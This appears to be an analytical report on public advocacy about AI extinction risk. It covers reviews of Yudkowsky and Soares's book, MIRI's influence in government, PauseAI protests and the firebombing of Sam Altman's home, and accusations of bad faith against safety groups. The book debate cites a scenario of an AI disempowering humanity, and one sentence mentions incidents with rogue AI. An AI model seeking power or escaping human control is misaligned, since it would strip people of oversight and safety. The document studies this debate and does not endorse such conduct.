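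Collier's review for Asterisk magazine, *More Was Possible*, is much harsher. Yudkowsky and Soares say humanity gets only one real attempt at aligning a superintelligence, because a failure would leave nobody to try again. Collier argues that this claim depends on a fast takeoff, a sudden jump from AI below human ability to AI far above it, and that Yudkowsky and Soares barely defend that premise. If progress is gradual, researchers can learn from many weaker systems first.

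The review also accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of never changing their minds. They argue in the book that AI will have alien goals partly because engineers train modern systems instead of designing them piece by piece. Yet Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he expected engineers to design AI by hand. Collier concludes that the thesis is "selectively permeable to evidence". This criticism is more damaging than Kraus's because listeners can forgive an expert for being too confident, but they have little reason to trust one whose conclusions don't depend on the facts.

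Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, answered the first charge in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. Harms thinks a fast takeoff is fairly likely but says the argument doesn't need one. Harms points out that Sable can't improve itself much until after it has disempowered humanity. Harms considers current safety research valuable but not sufficient, and compares the situation to an asteroid spotted late. Past space missions would help, but people would still have only one attempt to deflect it.

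MIRI also replied that its views had changed and become more pessimistic. It once feared that an AI might absorb most human values but miss a vital one, and it now doubts that current training methods would get even that close. This does answer the complaint about fixed beliefs, although a sceptic will notice that the new evidence again made the authors more worried.

Three founders of the AI company Mechanize made a related complaint in the title of their response, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). They write that critics often tell them their work will destroy the world, but that the AI safety community has no single standard argument for them to answer, so they answered Yudkowsky and Soares. They have a commercial reason to reject the book's conclusion, but their choice of target still shows that stating a strong claim plainly gives opponents something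 definite to argue with.

### Objections to the remedy

Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban owning more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Companies train their best models on tens of thousands of chips. Collier reports that mainstream AI safety organisations think governments couldn't carry out this policy, and that it would wreck the world economy if they did. Harms replied that eight such chips cost more than $200,000, so hardly anyone keeps that many at home. People could go on using existing chatbots. Harms accepts that a halt might deprive the world of the extra growth from the next generation of AI, but says this is different from making anyone poorer than they are now.

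The philosopher Will MacAskill, a co-founder of the effective altruism movement, posted a short review of the book on Twitter that drew more than 100,000 views. He found the arguments weaker than he had expected. He also thought a global ban was extremely unlikely, could do harm by letting slower companies catch up, and distracted people from practical measures. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at between 1% and 10%, and he called the risk enormously important.

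MacAskill later described trying to persuade someone rich enough to double all charitable funding for AI safety to start giving. The potential donor took the risk of takeover very seriously, but assumed that "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, and was annoyed because that seemed foolish. MacAskill guessed that Yudkowsky's TIME article was largely to blame. This is a single conversation and its cause is a guess, but it is among the few concrete reports of a candid advocate damaging someone else's credibility. The donor objected to the proposed ban, not to the mention of extinction. MacAskill also said that such effects were no reason for anyone to mislead people about their views.

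A MIRI staff member first read MacAskill's review as a call for governments to let companies race. MacAskill replied that he didn't think that, and that the option of slowing AI down later would be extremely valuable. The staff member accepted the correction, then asked why the review hadn't mentioned how much they agreed on. The staff member cared more about that agreement than about the exact odds, as Soares had when his readers gave lower estimates. A safety researcher answered that the authors had chosen to build the book around near-certain extinction, so reviewers were entitled to judge that claim. This seems fair. MacAskill might have supported a book arguing that companies are taking an unacceptable risk.

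The authors are almost sure that superintelligence would kill everyone, so arguing only that the risk is unacceptable would have been another way of moderating their message. Advocates who put the risk at 10% could make that argument without softening their view, and the reviews give them little reason to avoid the word "extinction".

### Objections to the tone

Some reviewers disliked the writing more than the argument. The headline of Transformer's *Book Review* says the book should be a wake-up call but calls it a chore to read. A ruder summary, printed above The Spectator Australia's *The end is nigh* (2025), describes a mixture of "third-rate sci-fi", poor technical analysis and bad geopolitics. Of all these verdicts, that summary is the closest to the ridicule that advocates of moderation expect. But the review itself begins by saying that Yudkowsky deserves a hearing, unlike most people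 who shout that the sky is falling. Its reasons include that he helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder, and that Sam Altman said Yudkowsky had influenced OpenAI.

Those credentials also count against him, since they suggest that his early talk about superintelligence encouraged people to build it. Transformer makes the same point, calling the warnings "intoxicating" as well as alarming.

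Collier objected to the authors' tone, saying they seem to regard most other safety researchers as idiots and to resent having to explain what they find obvious. Harms conceded that MIRI can be abrasively dismissive, but noted that the authors have often praised researchers who study the inner workings of AI systems. Authors can avoid giving this kind of offence even if they are certain that everyone is in danger.

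Neither Kraus nor Collier suggests that the authors are insincere. Collier recommends that curious readers skip the book and read Yudkowsky's old blog posts, where they will at least find "the real argument". Collier wanted a fuller statement of an extreme view, which is nearly the opposite of punishing candor. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* says that the only question worth asking about such a book is whether its claim is correct.

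These reviewers were unusually open to the subject. Collier says she worries about superintelligence herself, and Kraus used to work at the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied for AI safety laws. Someone who thinks the topic is absurd has little reason to write thousands of words about which premises need more support. The detailed reviews can therefore show where people who are already concerned disagree, but they are a poor guide to how unconvinced readers react to the word "extinction".

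### How far the message reached in government

MIRI had access to American politicians before its 2025 book came out. In a written statement for a Senate forum in December 2023, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, said that human extinction was the most likely result of building smarter-than-human AI before solving alignment. Soares says that various officials in Washington agreed with him about superintelligence but couldn't do much unless far more of their colleagues agreed too.

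In a fundraising appeal ten weeks after the book's publication, MIRI said that its conversations with policymakers felt more productive than a year earlier, and that several members of Congress had said the book had a valuable effect on their thinking. It didn't name them, and it added that nobody yet knew how much of this would lead to action. When a potential donor asked which of MIRI's projects had succeeded and how it could tell, an employee said that the book felt like "a slam dunk" but didn't offer a way to measure its success. MIRI also said in the appeal that it needed to hire someone to find out which of its arguments and formats worked. Apart from a survey of one Harvard audience, it has published little evidence on this since.

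Somebody who briefs ministers' advisers and senior civil servants in Europe gives a very different account. Of the policymakers this person deals with, perhaps 2% know enough about the danger to have an opinion, and another 10% have mainly heard it dismissed. The remaining 88% have never discussed it, including some in very important positions on AI. The only policymaker in the briefer's circles who had ever brought up the book was Lord Clement-Jones, who chairs the British Parliament's all-party group on AI. The briefer suspected that he was already sympathetic.

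Both accounts could easily be accurate. Soares describes what happens when an official meets him, while the briefer noted who mentioned the book without prompting, which is a much harder test. The briefer also works in Europe, far from MIRI's main audience in Washington. When Lord Hunt opened the House of Lords debate on a moratorium in January 2026, he named ControlAI as part of an emerging international coalition, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). The briefer's percentages are rough estimates from one person's contacts, but they are a useful correction to the bestseller lists, because a book can sell very well and still reach almost no one who writes AI policy.

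MIRI received at least two formal invitations in autumn 2025. Bourgon testified in Canada in late November, and Aaron Scher, a MIRI researcher, spoke on an expert panel for the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers about how to verify agreements on AI. MIRI had expected bluntness to get it "discounted or uninvited". If it did, these invitations suggest that the penalty was small or didn't last. It is unclear how much the book helped, because ControlAI had been briefing Canadian lawmakers for months, and governments want technical advice on verification whether or not they know about the book.

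In January 2026 Brad Sherman, a member of the US House of Representatives, held up a copy of the book at a congressional hearing. The following month he cited it when announcing a bill. MIRI quotes him as saying that the country spends trillions on making AI more powerful and almost nothing on keeping it controllable. Before publication, MIRI had lacked this kind of public support from a serving politician. MIRI was pleased, but Sherman was proposing an American law, and it repeated that only international coordination would be enough.

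Senator Bernie Sanders went further, releasing a video of a briefing he received from Yudkowsky, Soares and other researchers. On 30 April, seven months after the book came out, he hosted an online forum on the existential threat of AI and the need for international cooperation, where he compared a possible AI treaty to the nuclear agreements of the Cold War. He told viewers that there had been "no serious discussion about this existential threat", in remarks that MIRI reprinted. By then MIRI had won over at least one prominent politician but had not started a debate among his colleagues.

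That debate came in September 2026, and the timing makes it hard to credit the book. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) links the alarm to warnings that week from people inside Anthropic that AI could end humanity. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reports that, for a briefing of senators from both parties, Sanders chose Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, an AI company. MIRI itself wrote in the autumn that the danger had become known in the policy world "only recently", and that the global conversation had begun after a resignation at Anthropic, calls from AI company heads for a possible slowdown, and a series of incidents with rogue AI.

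## PauseAI's protests and the problem of association with violence

PauseAI asks people to spend a Saturday protesting, whereas MIRI asked the public to read a book, so PauseAI's protests show more directly how many people will act on a warning about extinction. The protests also mean that PauseAI may be blamed for the actions of people it doesn't know, because anyone can join.

### Turnout at the protests

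In October 2023, PauseAI and its partners planned same-day protests in seven places across six countries, advertised in *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever* as the biggest so far. But as late as about spring 2025, the British chapter's largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people, according to *One Year of PauseAI UK*, a review by the chapter's director, Joseph Miller.

On 28 February 2026, about 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta. They wanted the heads of AI companies to say publicly that they would support a pause. PauseAI (2026) called the march the largest protest ever focused specifically on AI.

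Not all the marchers came because of extinction risk. PauseAI UK organised the march with Pull the Plug, which campaigns on present harms, and Miller says the two groups had equal numbers. A reader suggested counting only 150 people for PauseAI, which Miller thought slightly low because many had come for both groups. He also said the total was very uncertain. Pull the Plug put it at 500. The reporter for Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* asked marchers about a current dispute over AI and found that they hadn't been following it, so word of the march had evidently spread beyond policy insiders.

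Miller estimates, very roughly, that attendance has doubled every seven months. At that rate, 300 people in February would become about 700 by November. One press account put PauseAI UK's November march at around 1,000 people and another put it only in the hundreds, so turnout may have been above or below that projection. Turnout also depends heavily on preparation. Miller blames an unusually small protest in February 2025 on having been too busy to organise it properly.

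Protests in other cities have drawn fewer people. Transformer estimated that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people attended Stop the AI Race, a San Francisco protest in March 2026, although Soares and Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, both spoke there. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told the magazine that conversations about extinction among rich technologists would never bring hundreds of people to a protest. London is a partial counterexample, since some of the protesters there came about other issues.

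PauseAI UK doesn't rely on extinction risk alone either. Miller expects job losses and autonomous weapons to motivate many people more, and he treats these worries as a stepping stone. He thinks having the main demand in its name protects the group from drifting too far.

### Lawmakers and the letter to Google DeepMind

PauseAI UK won its widest political support with an August 2025 open letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary pledges that AI companies had made the year before. Sixty-three British politicians signed it. In its article on the letter, TIME established that the company hadn't given the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it. A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The letter may have helped, but Google could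 have planned this anyway.

A politician can sign such a letter without believing anything about superintelligence. Miller says PauseAI UK sometimes pushes for smaller measures partly because they add to its influence and credibility. He says this letter helped establish the group's voice in British policy. ControlAI took more than a year to collect twice as many signatures for a statement that mentions extinction, though the two groups may have put in very different amounts of work.

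Some of the MPs who signed went on to speak in a debate on AI safety in December 2025, which PauseAI UK had proposed and helped to organise. The group sent a memo to every MP and drafted some of the speeches. Miller later named three MPs who he believed had used the notes. One of them, Iqbal Mohamed, went on to propose a PauseAI amendment to the same cybersecurity bill that ControlAI was trying to amend, and asked for the group's advice before questioning ministers. Miller also said that a documentary screening in Parliament had attracted two MPs, one peer and four or five staffers. These results are modest, but PauseAI UK is small. It costs about £100,000 a year to run and has around 20 volunteers who put in more than three hours a month behind the scenes.

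PauseAI US, a fully independent organisation, is more direct. In April 2026 it held a conference in Washington to train volunteers and send them to congressional offices. They were first to ask for a global treaty to halt frontier AI and a public statement on extinction risk. As a compromise, they could ask for support for the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bipartisan Senate bill. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* (2026), by a MIRI employee who attended in a personal capacity, says the organisers arranged for at least sixty people to meet congressional aides. The writer thought the meetings had made progress but found the aides hard to read, since being polite is part of their job.

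Connor Leahy, a guest speaker, told the volunteers about a staffer who asked whether they were "the idiots who want China to win". Leahy answered that pausing alone would obviously be dumb and that the two countries needed to negotiate, as rivals did in the Cold War. The staffer reportedly replied "huh". Like the donor whom MacAskill tried to persuade, the staffer objected to the remedy, not to the idea that AI could kill everyone.

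### The data-centre comparison

The technology founder who wants campaigns to start with present harms compares the February march with a petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. More than 1,800 people signed the petition, and the project collapsed. The founder thinks the difference between the two confirms the result of an experiment in which extinction motivated people less than other AI harms did.

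The comparison is weak evidence about framing because signing a petition takes a minute and a march takes most of a day. Among low-effort actions, ControlAI's American supporters have sent about a hundred times as many messages against superintelligence as the petition had signatures, although ControlAI could draw on a whole country rather than one town. The founder also picked a successful petition from a movement with more than 800 local groups.

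The residents' biggest advantage was that they were opposing a specific building. People who live near a proposed data centre know where it will stand, can ask how it will affect their water and electricity bills, and can find out which local officials have the power to refuse it. If they win, the data centre doesn't get built. A Londoner on a PauseAI march is seeking agreement from foreign executives, and eventually several governments, and may never learn whether turning up made any difference. Someone marching against biased hiring software would have much the same problem, even though that harm is already happening.

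Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, wrote in Waging Nonviolence in 2025 that a movement needs, among other things, a shared grievance, resources, political openings and trigger events. A planning decision gives residents both a trigger and an opening. A fairer test of framing would be to send similar households one of two leaflets about the same building, either about water or about extinction.

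### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Prosecutors say that at about 3:30 a.m. on 10 April 2026, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old Texan, threw a lit Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and set fire to the top of the driveway gate. Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* reports that, according to prosecutors, he then travelled about three miles to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break in with a chair and threatened to burn the building down before police arrested him. Prosecutors also say he had come from Texas with a gun and a list of targets, intending to kill Altman. No one was hurt.

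Moreno-Gama faces eight state charges, including two of attempted murder, and two federal charges. Newsday (2026) reported that he pleaded not guilty in state court on 5 May and that his writings, according to court filings, warned of "impending extinction". A judge then ordered him to stay in custody until trial. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that in June police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout and who they thought might be an accomplice. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis. In July, a court heard that he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which usually means treatment instead of prosecution, but the defence wasn't seeking it at that point (Rodríguez, 2026, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*). The judge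 set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

Some online commentators called the man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home a PauseAI activist. In its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence, and said he had joined its public Discord server about two years earlier. He posted 34 messages there, none of which explicitly called for violence, though moderators thought one was ambiguous and warned him. The group said he had never held a role, joined a campaign or attended an event. It banned him after the attack, and a moderator started deleting his messages but stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might need them. Discord also banned him, for "off-platform behavior", according to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026). Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, quotes a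 December 2025 post in which he wrote that it was "time to actually act", which could mean either peaceful or violent action. The server belonged to the global organisation, and PauseAI US organises its volunteers elsewhere.

Stop AI is a separate group that Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded in 2024 after falling out with Elmore, who rejected their plans for illegal civil disobedience. "I kicked them out", she told Goldman. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers warned police that Kirchner was threatening to murder people at its offices. Kirchner had allegedly assaulted another Stop AI leader during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence, and he then disappeared. In statements reproduced in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, Stop AI said it had alerted security at the major AI companies, and PauseAI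 US condemned violence and threats.

Moreno-Gama had also joined Stop AI's public forum. Stop AI says he asked whether talking about violence would get him banned, was firmly told that it would, and stopped posting several months before the attack.

### Whether extinction language invites violence

Some Silicon Valley figures accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, was more careful. She told Goldman that Elmore never advocates violence but does raise the stakes. In her view, apocalyptic talk from people like Elmore and Yudkowsky can radicalise anxious young followers who are looking for a purpose, even if nobody tells them to hurt anyone.

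Someone who believes that a few executives are about to kill everyone may come to see violence against them as self-defence. According to the document that the authorities attribute to Moreno-Gama, quoted in WTOP's *Suspect in Molotov attack at Sam Altman's California home* (2026), anyone who urges others to kill must lead by example to show sincerity. This horribly distorts an argument that candid advocates make, that people won't believe in an enormous fear if the speaker acts as though it were small.

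PauseAI answers that it gives frightened people something peaceful to do. At its American conference, it told volunteers to be nonviolent and follow the law scrupulously. In its statement, it argues that without organised movements, desperate people would act alone, with nobody urging restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, also said the attack made nonviolent organising more important.

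Moreno-Gama's history counts against this reply. Peaceful campaigns were open to him for about two years, one group warned him, and another told him that talk of violence would get him banned. If the charges are true, none of this stopped him. But nobody can count the people whom a march or a petition has kept from doing something worse, so one failure is weak evidence about whether the approach works overall.

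Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing groups that want regulation or a pause with those that want to destroy technology by force. He thought ignoring the former could make violence more likely, and cited the Luddites, English textile workers who turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints about machinery.

There are other reasons to doubt that extinction language is the main cause. Transformer notes that climate campaigners' decades of warnings about catastrophe haven't led to the violence one would expect if such warnings reliably radicalised people. Within 48 hours of the firebombing, police arrested two people, reportedly unconnected to Moreno-Gama, for shooting at Altman's house. Strangers on Instagram cheered the firebombing, much as others had celebrated the killing of a health insurance executive in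 2024. Many people seem to resent rich executives without holding any particular view about superintelligence.

Even so, the writings attributed to Moreno-Gama are about extinction, and his lawyer says he had been publicly advocating peaceful measures against AI's danger to humanity. If the allegations are true, his fear of extinction probably helped determine whom he attacked, even if psychosis explains why he attacked anyone. One attack can be enough to damage a movement, so advocates can't fully disown this risk by pointing out that millions of people have heard the same warning without becoming violent.

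### Meetings, money and allies after the attack

Elmore was on her way to Washington for the April conference when the attack happened, and she faced questions about it when she landed. The demonstration at the Capitol apparently took place three days later, with meetings in congressional offices that day and the next. The MIRI employee mentions some cancellations, without giving reasons, and an aide who asked to move a meeting forward. The employee describes no office that brought up the attack. Congressional offices were still willing to meet PauseAI US volunteers days after the attack, even if it reduced the group's access.

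The same employee, who worked for an allied organisation, had expected to disagree with PauseAI more, based on arguments online, but came away more willing to support it. This happened in the week when being associated with PauseAI looked most embarrassing.

Its best-known funder, the Future of Life Institute, didn't abandon it either. The institute was PauseAI's largest single funder at the time, according to Goldman. In *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026), published on the day of the attack, Anthony Aguirre condemned the attack "in the strongest possible terms". The next month the institute announced its grant to PauseAI US. It may have settled on the grant before April, but it was still willing to publicise the connection. PauseAI UK had said in the first half of 2026 that it had no funding beyond June, yet it held a march in November.

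The most visible damage is to people's time and morale. Elmore complained of being "really smeared" while trying to talk about lawful campaigning, and Sizemore said some Stop AI members were anxious about being linked to the attack. Lost funding and access would be harder to detect, because donors who look elsewhere and legislators who leave an email unanswered don't announce it. The November turnout doesn't show how much harm the attack did, because AI had become much bigger news by then and might have drawn a larger crowd had the attack not happened.

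The Center for AI Safety provides a clearer case of an organisation distancing itself, though one unrelated to Moreno-Gama. It parted ways with John Sherman a little over two weeks after hiring him to direct its public engagement. Clips had surfaced of a podcast in which he said people ought to respond to the AI race by marching on the companies' laboratories to "burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut the technology down. The Center had put its name to a warning about extinction in 2023, so the word "extinction" can hardly have been the problem.

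## Accusations of bad faith against both kinds of group

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed incendiary talk from "doomers" for the firebombing of Sam Altman's home, according to *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), a Washington Post report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. His complaint was about the effects of a warning, not the speaker's motives, so it could apply to a sincere speaker and is not an accusation of bad faith.

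If Soares is right about evasion, accusations of a hidden agenda should fall mainly on advocates who moderate their message. Critics can still say that a fully open group wants money, that its members belong to a cult or a political faction, or that they lack the standing to be heard. For example, a company could be completely open about a danger and still hope to profit from the rules that follow.

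### Twelve accusations from 2023 to 2026

The twelve accusations in the table aren't a random sample. Most are American, nearly all attracted some publicity, and little-known groups are missing because few people attack them. The table can show what critics say about different kinds of group, but not how often they say it.

Half of them are articles or posts. Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* in October 2023. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, by Müller and Spielkamp, sets out the objections of AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates the harm automated systems do. *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* (Weiss-Blatt, 2026) criticises a documentary about AI risk.

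The other three date from September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction. Goertzel's *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) questioned how Coxon had presented himself. So did a post by the news outlet Pirate Wires, which SmokingJoe (2026) copied to a forum in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public*. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) attacked METR, a nonprofit that tests what advanced AI models can do.

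| Date | Accuser | Target | Charge | Evidence offered | Reply or outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Politico and the critics it quoted | Open Philanthropy and the Horizon fellows (moderated) | A funder is quietly steering Congress towards extinction risk | Grants, job placements, a recruitment document, an email | Horizon denied pursuing policy goals, and others repeated the charge |
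| After August 2025 | AlgorithmWatch | Effective altruists and longtermists (mixed) | Their apparently neutral priorities suit AI companies | Grants and one Senate fellow | US officials later attacked effective altruism too |
| 2025 | OpenAI | Encode, the Midas Project and other nonprofits (moderated) | Rivals secretly fund them | New critics appeared after Elon Musk challenged its restructuring | Groups denied it, and some lost access to insurance |
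| October 2025 | David Sacks | Anthropic (candid, but a company) | Fear-mongering for regulatory capture | Anthropic's role in state regulation | Anthropic rejected the charge, and Sacks repeated it in 2026 |
| November 2025 | David Sacks | Open Philanthropy and groups it funds (both kinds) | A $1 billion plot created public distrust of AI | Research on who funds whom | The funder said it supports nonpartisan work |
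| By April 2026 | Industry-backed super PACs | AI safety groups in general (both kinds) | Their rules would favour Anthropic | Safety donors invested early in Anthropic | Anthropic said all AI companies need scrutiny, including itself |
| By spring 2026 | Marc Andreessen | People who publicise AI risk (mostly candid) | "Propaganda" paid for with "dark money" | None in the quoted remark | Two groups discussed their payments with a reporter |
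| April 2026 | Nirit Weiss-Blatt | Eliezer Yudkowsky (candid) | He doesn't belong beside a leading scientist | He wrote Harry Potter fan fiction | The film's makers had offered a range of experts as balance |
| September 2026 | Ben Goertzel | Jacob Coxon (candid) | He left out his ties to an ideological network | A fellowship and a scholarship | Coxon had said his resignation was no stunt |
| September 2026 | Pirate Wires | Jacob Coxon (candid) | A PR firm booked his interviews, despite his denial | Unnamed sources | A conservative site repeated the story |
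| September 2026 | Foundation for Freedom Online | METR (technical) | Partisans are posing as neutral experts | The chief executive's politics, ties to RAND | Attacks on METR rose sharply on Twitter |
| September 2026 | Pentagon officials | Effective altruists (mixed) | A "dangerous" ideology used to pressure the military | The movement's beliefs | Public worry about AI seems to have kept growing |

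### Policy fellows and their funder

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2022 it effectively created the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays the salaries of technology specialists in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. American law allows this, and other nonprofits run similar programmes. Politico reported that by October 2023 the three senators helping the majority leader with AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow in their office. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require companies to get a licence to work on advanced AI, and whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

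Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress's attention away from bias, misinformation and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had helped write the Biden White House's proposed AI Bill of Rights, thought Congress would give AI one burst of attention and then move on, so he saw time spent on extinction as time lost. He said the network's influence was "all kind of hidden". David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the House's ethics office, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. He asked readers to imagine a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy staff through a foundation that looked independent.

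Much of the arrangement was public, though. Horizon's website listed fellows and their placements, and Blumenthal's fellow gave OpenAI as a past employer there. Open Philanthropy's interest in extinction risk was also publicly known. A busy senator probably wouldn't connect these facts as a reporter could, so the complaint is stronger as a demand for clearer labelling than as a claim of deceit.

Two documents come closer to showing a real gap between private and public positions. Both organisations said they didn't screen fellows for their beliefs about long-term risk. But an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 said the programme would consider people who shared its "interests in global catastrophic risks", though it added that candidates needn't hold any particular worldview. Horizon's page on the fellowship no longer mentions those shared interests. This looks like a mild preference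 that the organisers stopped mentioning rather than a secret test.

The second document is an April 2023 email from Jeff Alstott, a researcher at RAND, a think tank that received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. Alstott attached a licensing proposal, said he had shown it to about 40 congressional staffers, and asked the recipients to keep it and his name "off the public internet". RAND confirmed the email and said the proposal wasn't final. Alstott testified about existential risk at a Senate hearing five months later, so he wasn't hiding his fear of it. But he had kept the public from seeing a plan that staffers of both parties had already seen, and groups with other priorities had some reason to resent that.

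Writers who repeated the story tended to make it sound more sinister or more certain. Lazzaro (2023) wrote in a Fortune newsletter that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later revived the charge from the right. Müller and Spielkamp see a direct channel of influence in the case of a fellow who joined Senator Martin Heinrich's office in 2022, before Heinrich became one of four senators leading the chamber's work on AI. Those facts don't show that the fellow influenced him. Open Philanthropy's spokesman had said that it took no active part in choosing or placing fellows, and Heinrich's said that the senator made his own decisions.

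Journalists have since faced a similar charge. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* is about the Tarbell Center, which places fellows in newsrooms to report on AI. The Center's director replied that fellows and their editors have complete autonomy, and the Examiner acknowledged that some of the fellows' stories were about AI's benefits.

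### OpenAI's search for secret sponsors

Encode says on its homepage that AI could escape human control, so opponents had no hidden fear to expose. OpenAI questioned the funding of its critics instead. In 2025, during its legal fight with Elon Musk, it sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to small nonprofits that had criticised its plan to become a more conventional business. Its lawyer Ann O'Leary said the groups "duck, dodge, bob, and weave on who is really funding them", as The Decoder reported. Nathan Calvin of Encode answered that OpenAI seemed unable to believe that Encode's staff "actually care about this".

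According to Particle News, at least seven nonprofits received subpoenas from OpenAI. Six had no part in the company's lawsuit with Musk, and the seventh had only filed a supporting brief and denied any contact with him. Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, said the company wanted to know whether critics who had suddenly become active were coordinating with Musk, and who paid for their campaigns. Those were legitimate questions for a company in a lawsuit with a billionaire, but the demands went much further. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog called the Midas Project, said OpenAI asked for all of its communications with journalists, lawmakers, former OpenAI employees and other advocacy groups. The Decoder quotes him as saying he would have replied "man I wish" if the company had simply asked whether Musk funded him.

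thezvi, in *OpenAI #15*, argued that the supposed links to Musk and Meta had very clearly never existed, and that OpenAI was treating everyone who opposed it as part of one conspiracy. thezvi is a hostile commentator. But OpenAI's public case consisted of suspicious timing and unanswered questions about donors, and neither is evidence of a secret sponsor.

OpenAI's subpoenas had more concrete consequences than any other accusation in the table. Some nonprofits reported that insurers had refused to cover them and that legal work had slowed them down. A few OpenAI employees publicly questioned the tactic, which may have hurt the company's credibility too. Encode probably would have been targeted even if it had spoken more bluntly about extinction. It had fought OpenAI over SB 1047 and the company's restructuring, and it became a target because it might win.

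### Anthropic and the profit motive

Anthropic's experience shows that stating a fear openly doesn't stop people from suspecting a speaker who stands to gain. Its co-founder and head of policy, Jack Clark, published an essay in October 2025 saying he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading, according to *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025). 404 Media reported that Clark called AI "a real and mysterious creature" and wanted companies to be open about what they were building. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that he also held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups.

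In The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark calls the attack "perplexing" and says that Anthropic agrees with the administration in many areas. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in a statement to speak "honestly about risks and benefits", according to Market Briefs. Neither reply could settle the matter, because Sacks was responding to a frank expression of fear, not accusing Anthropic of hiding one. His theory requires only that frightening people leads to rules and that those rules hurt smaller companies more.

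Anthropic's support for regulation fits both that theory and sincere concern. In a survey of safety experts cited by Transformer, Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, said outsiders find it hard to trust stated motives when these "tend to lead to the same outcomes as deliberate power-seeking". Another respondent, METR's Daniel Filan, said that if people extremely worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might think something was going wrong.

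Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, gives three reasons to reject all theories that the warnings are about profit: experts with no ties to AI companies are just as worried, company heads gave the same warnings before they had companies, and such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". For the first, Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. The second is strong evidence that the fear isn't a sales pitch, since nobody can have invented it to promote a company that didn't exist yet. But someone can sincerely fear AI and still prefer, perhaps without noticing, whichever version of a law suits their employer.

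Licensing is a good test of that, because critics consider it the rule most likely to protect large AI companies from competition. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that only a few companies would be in a position to comply. Altman had recommended licensing to Congress. Clark opposed it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". At least on this question, Anthropic's co-founder argued against the policy that a company seeking regulatory capture would be expected to want. (Open Philanthropy's spokesman disputed the premise, saying that rules aimed at the most advanced models would burden rich companies and leave start-ups alone.)

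Sacks hadn't changed his mind by August 2026. On the podcast he co-hosts, the investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had told him that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Sacks called this "hubristic" and repeated the charge of regulatory capture (Fortune, 2026). Baker's story was second-hand, but Sacks's response shows how people interpret a rumour through suspicions they already hold.

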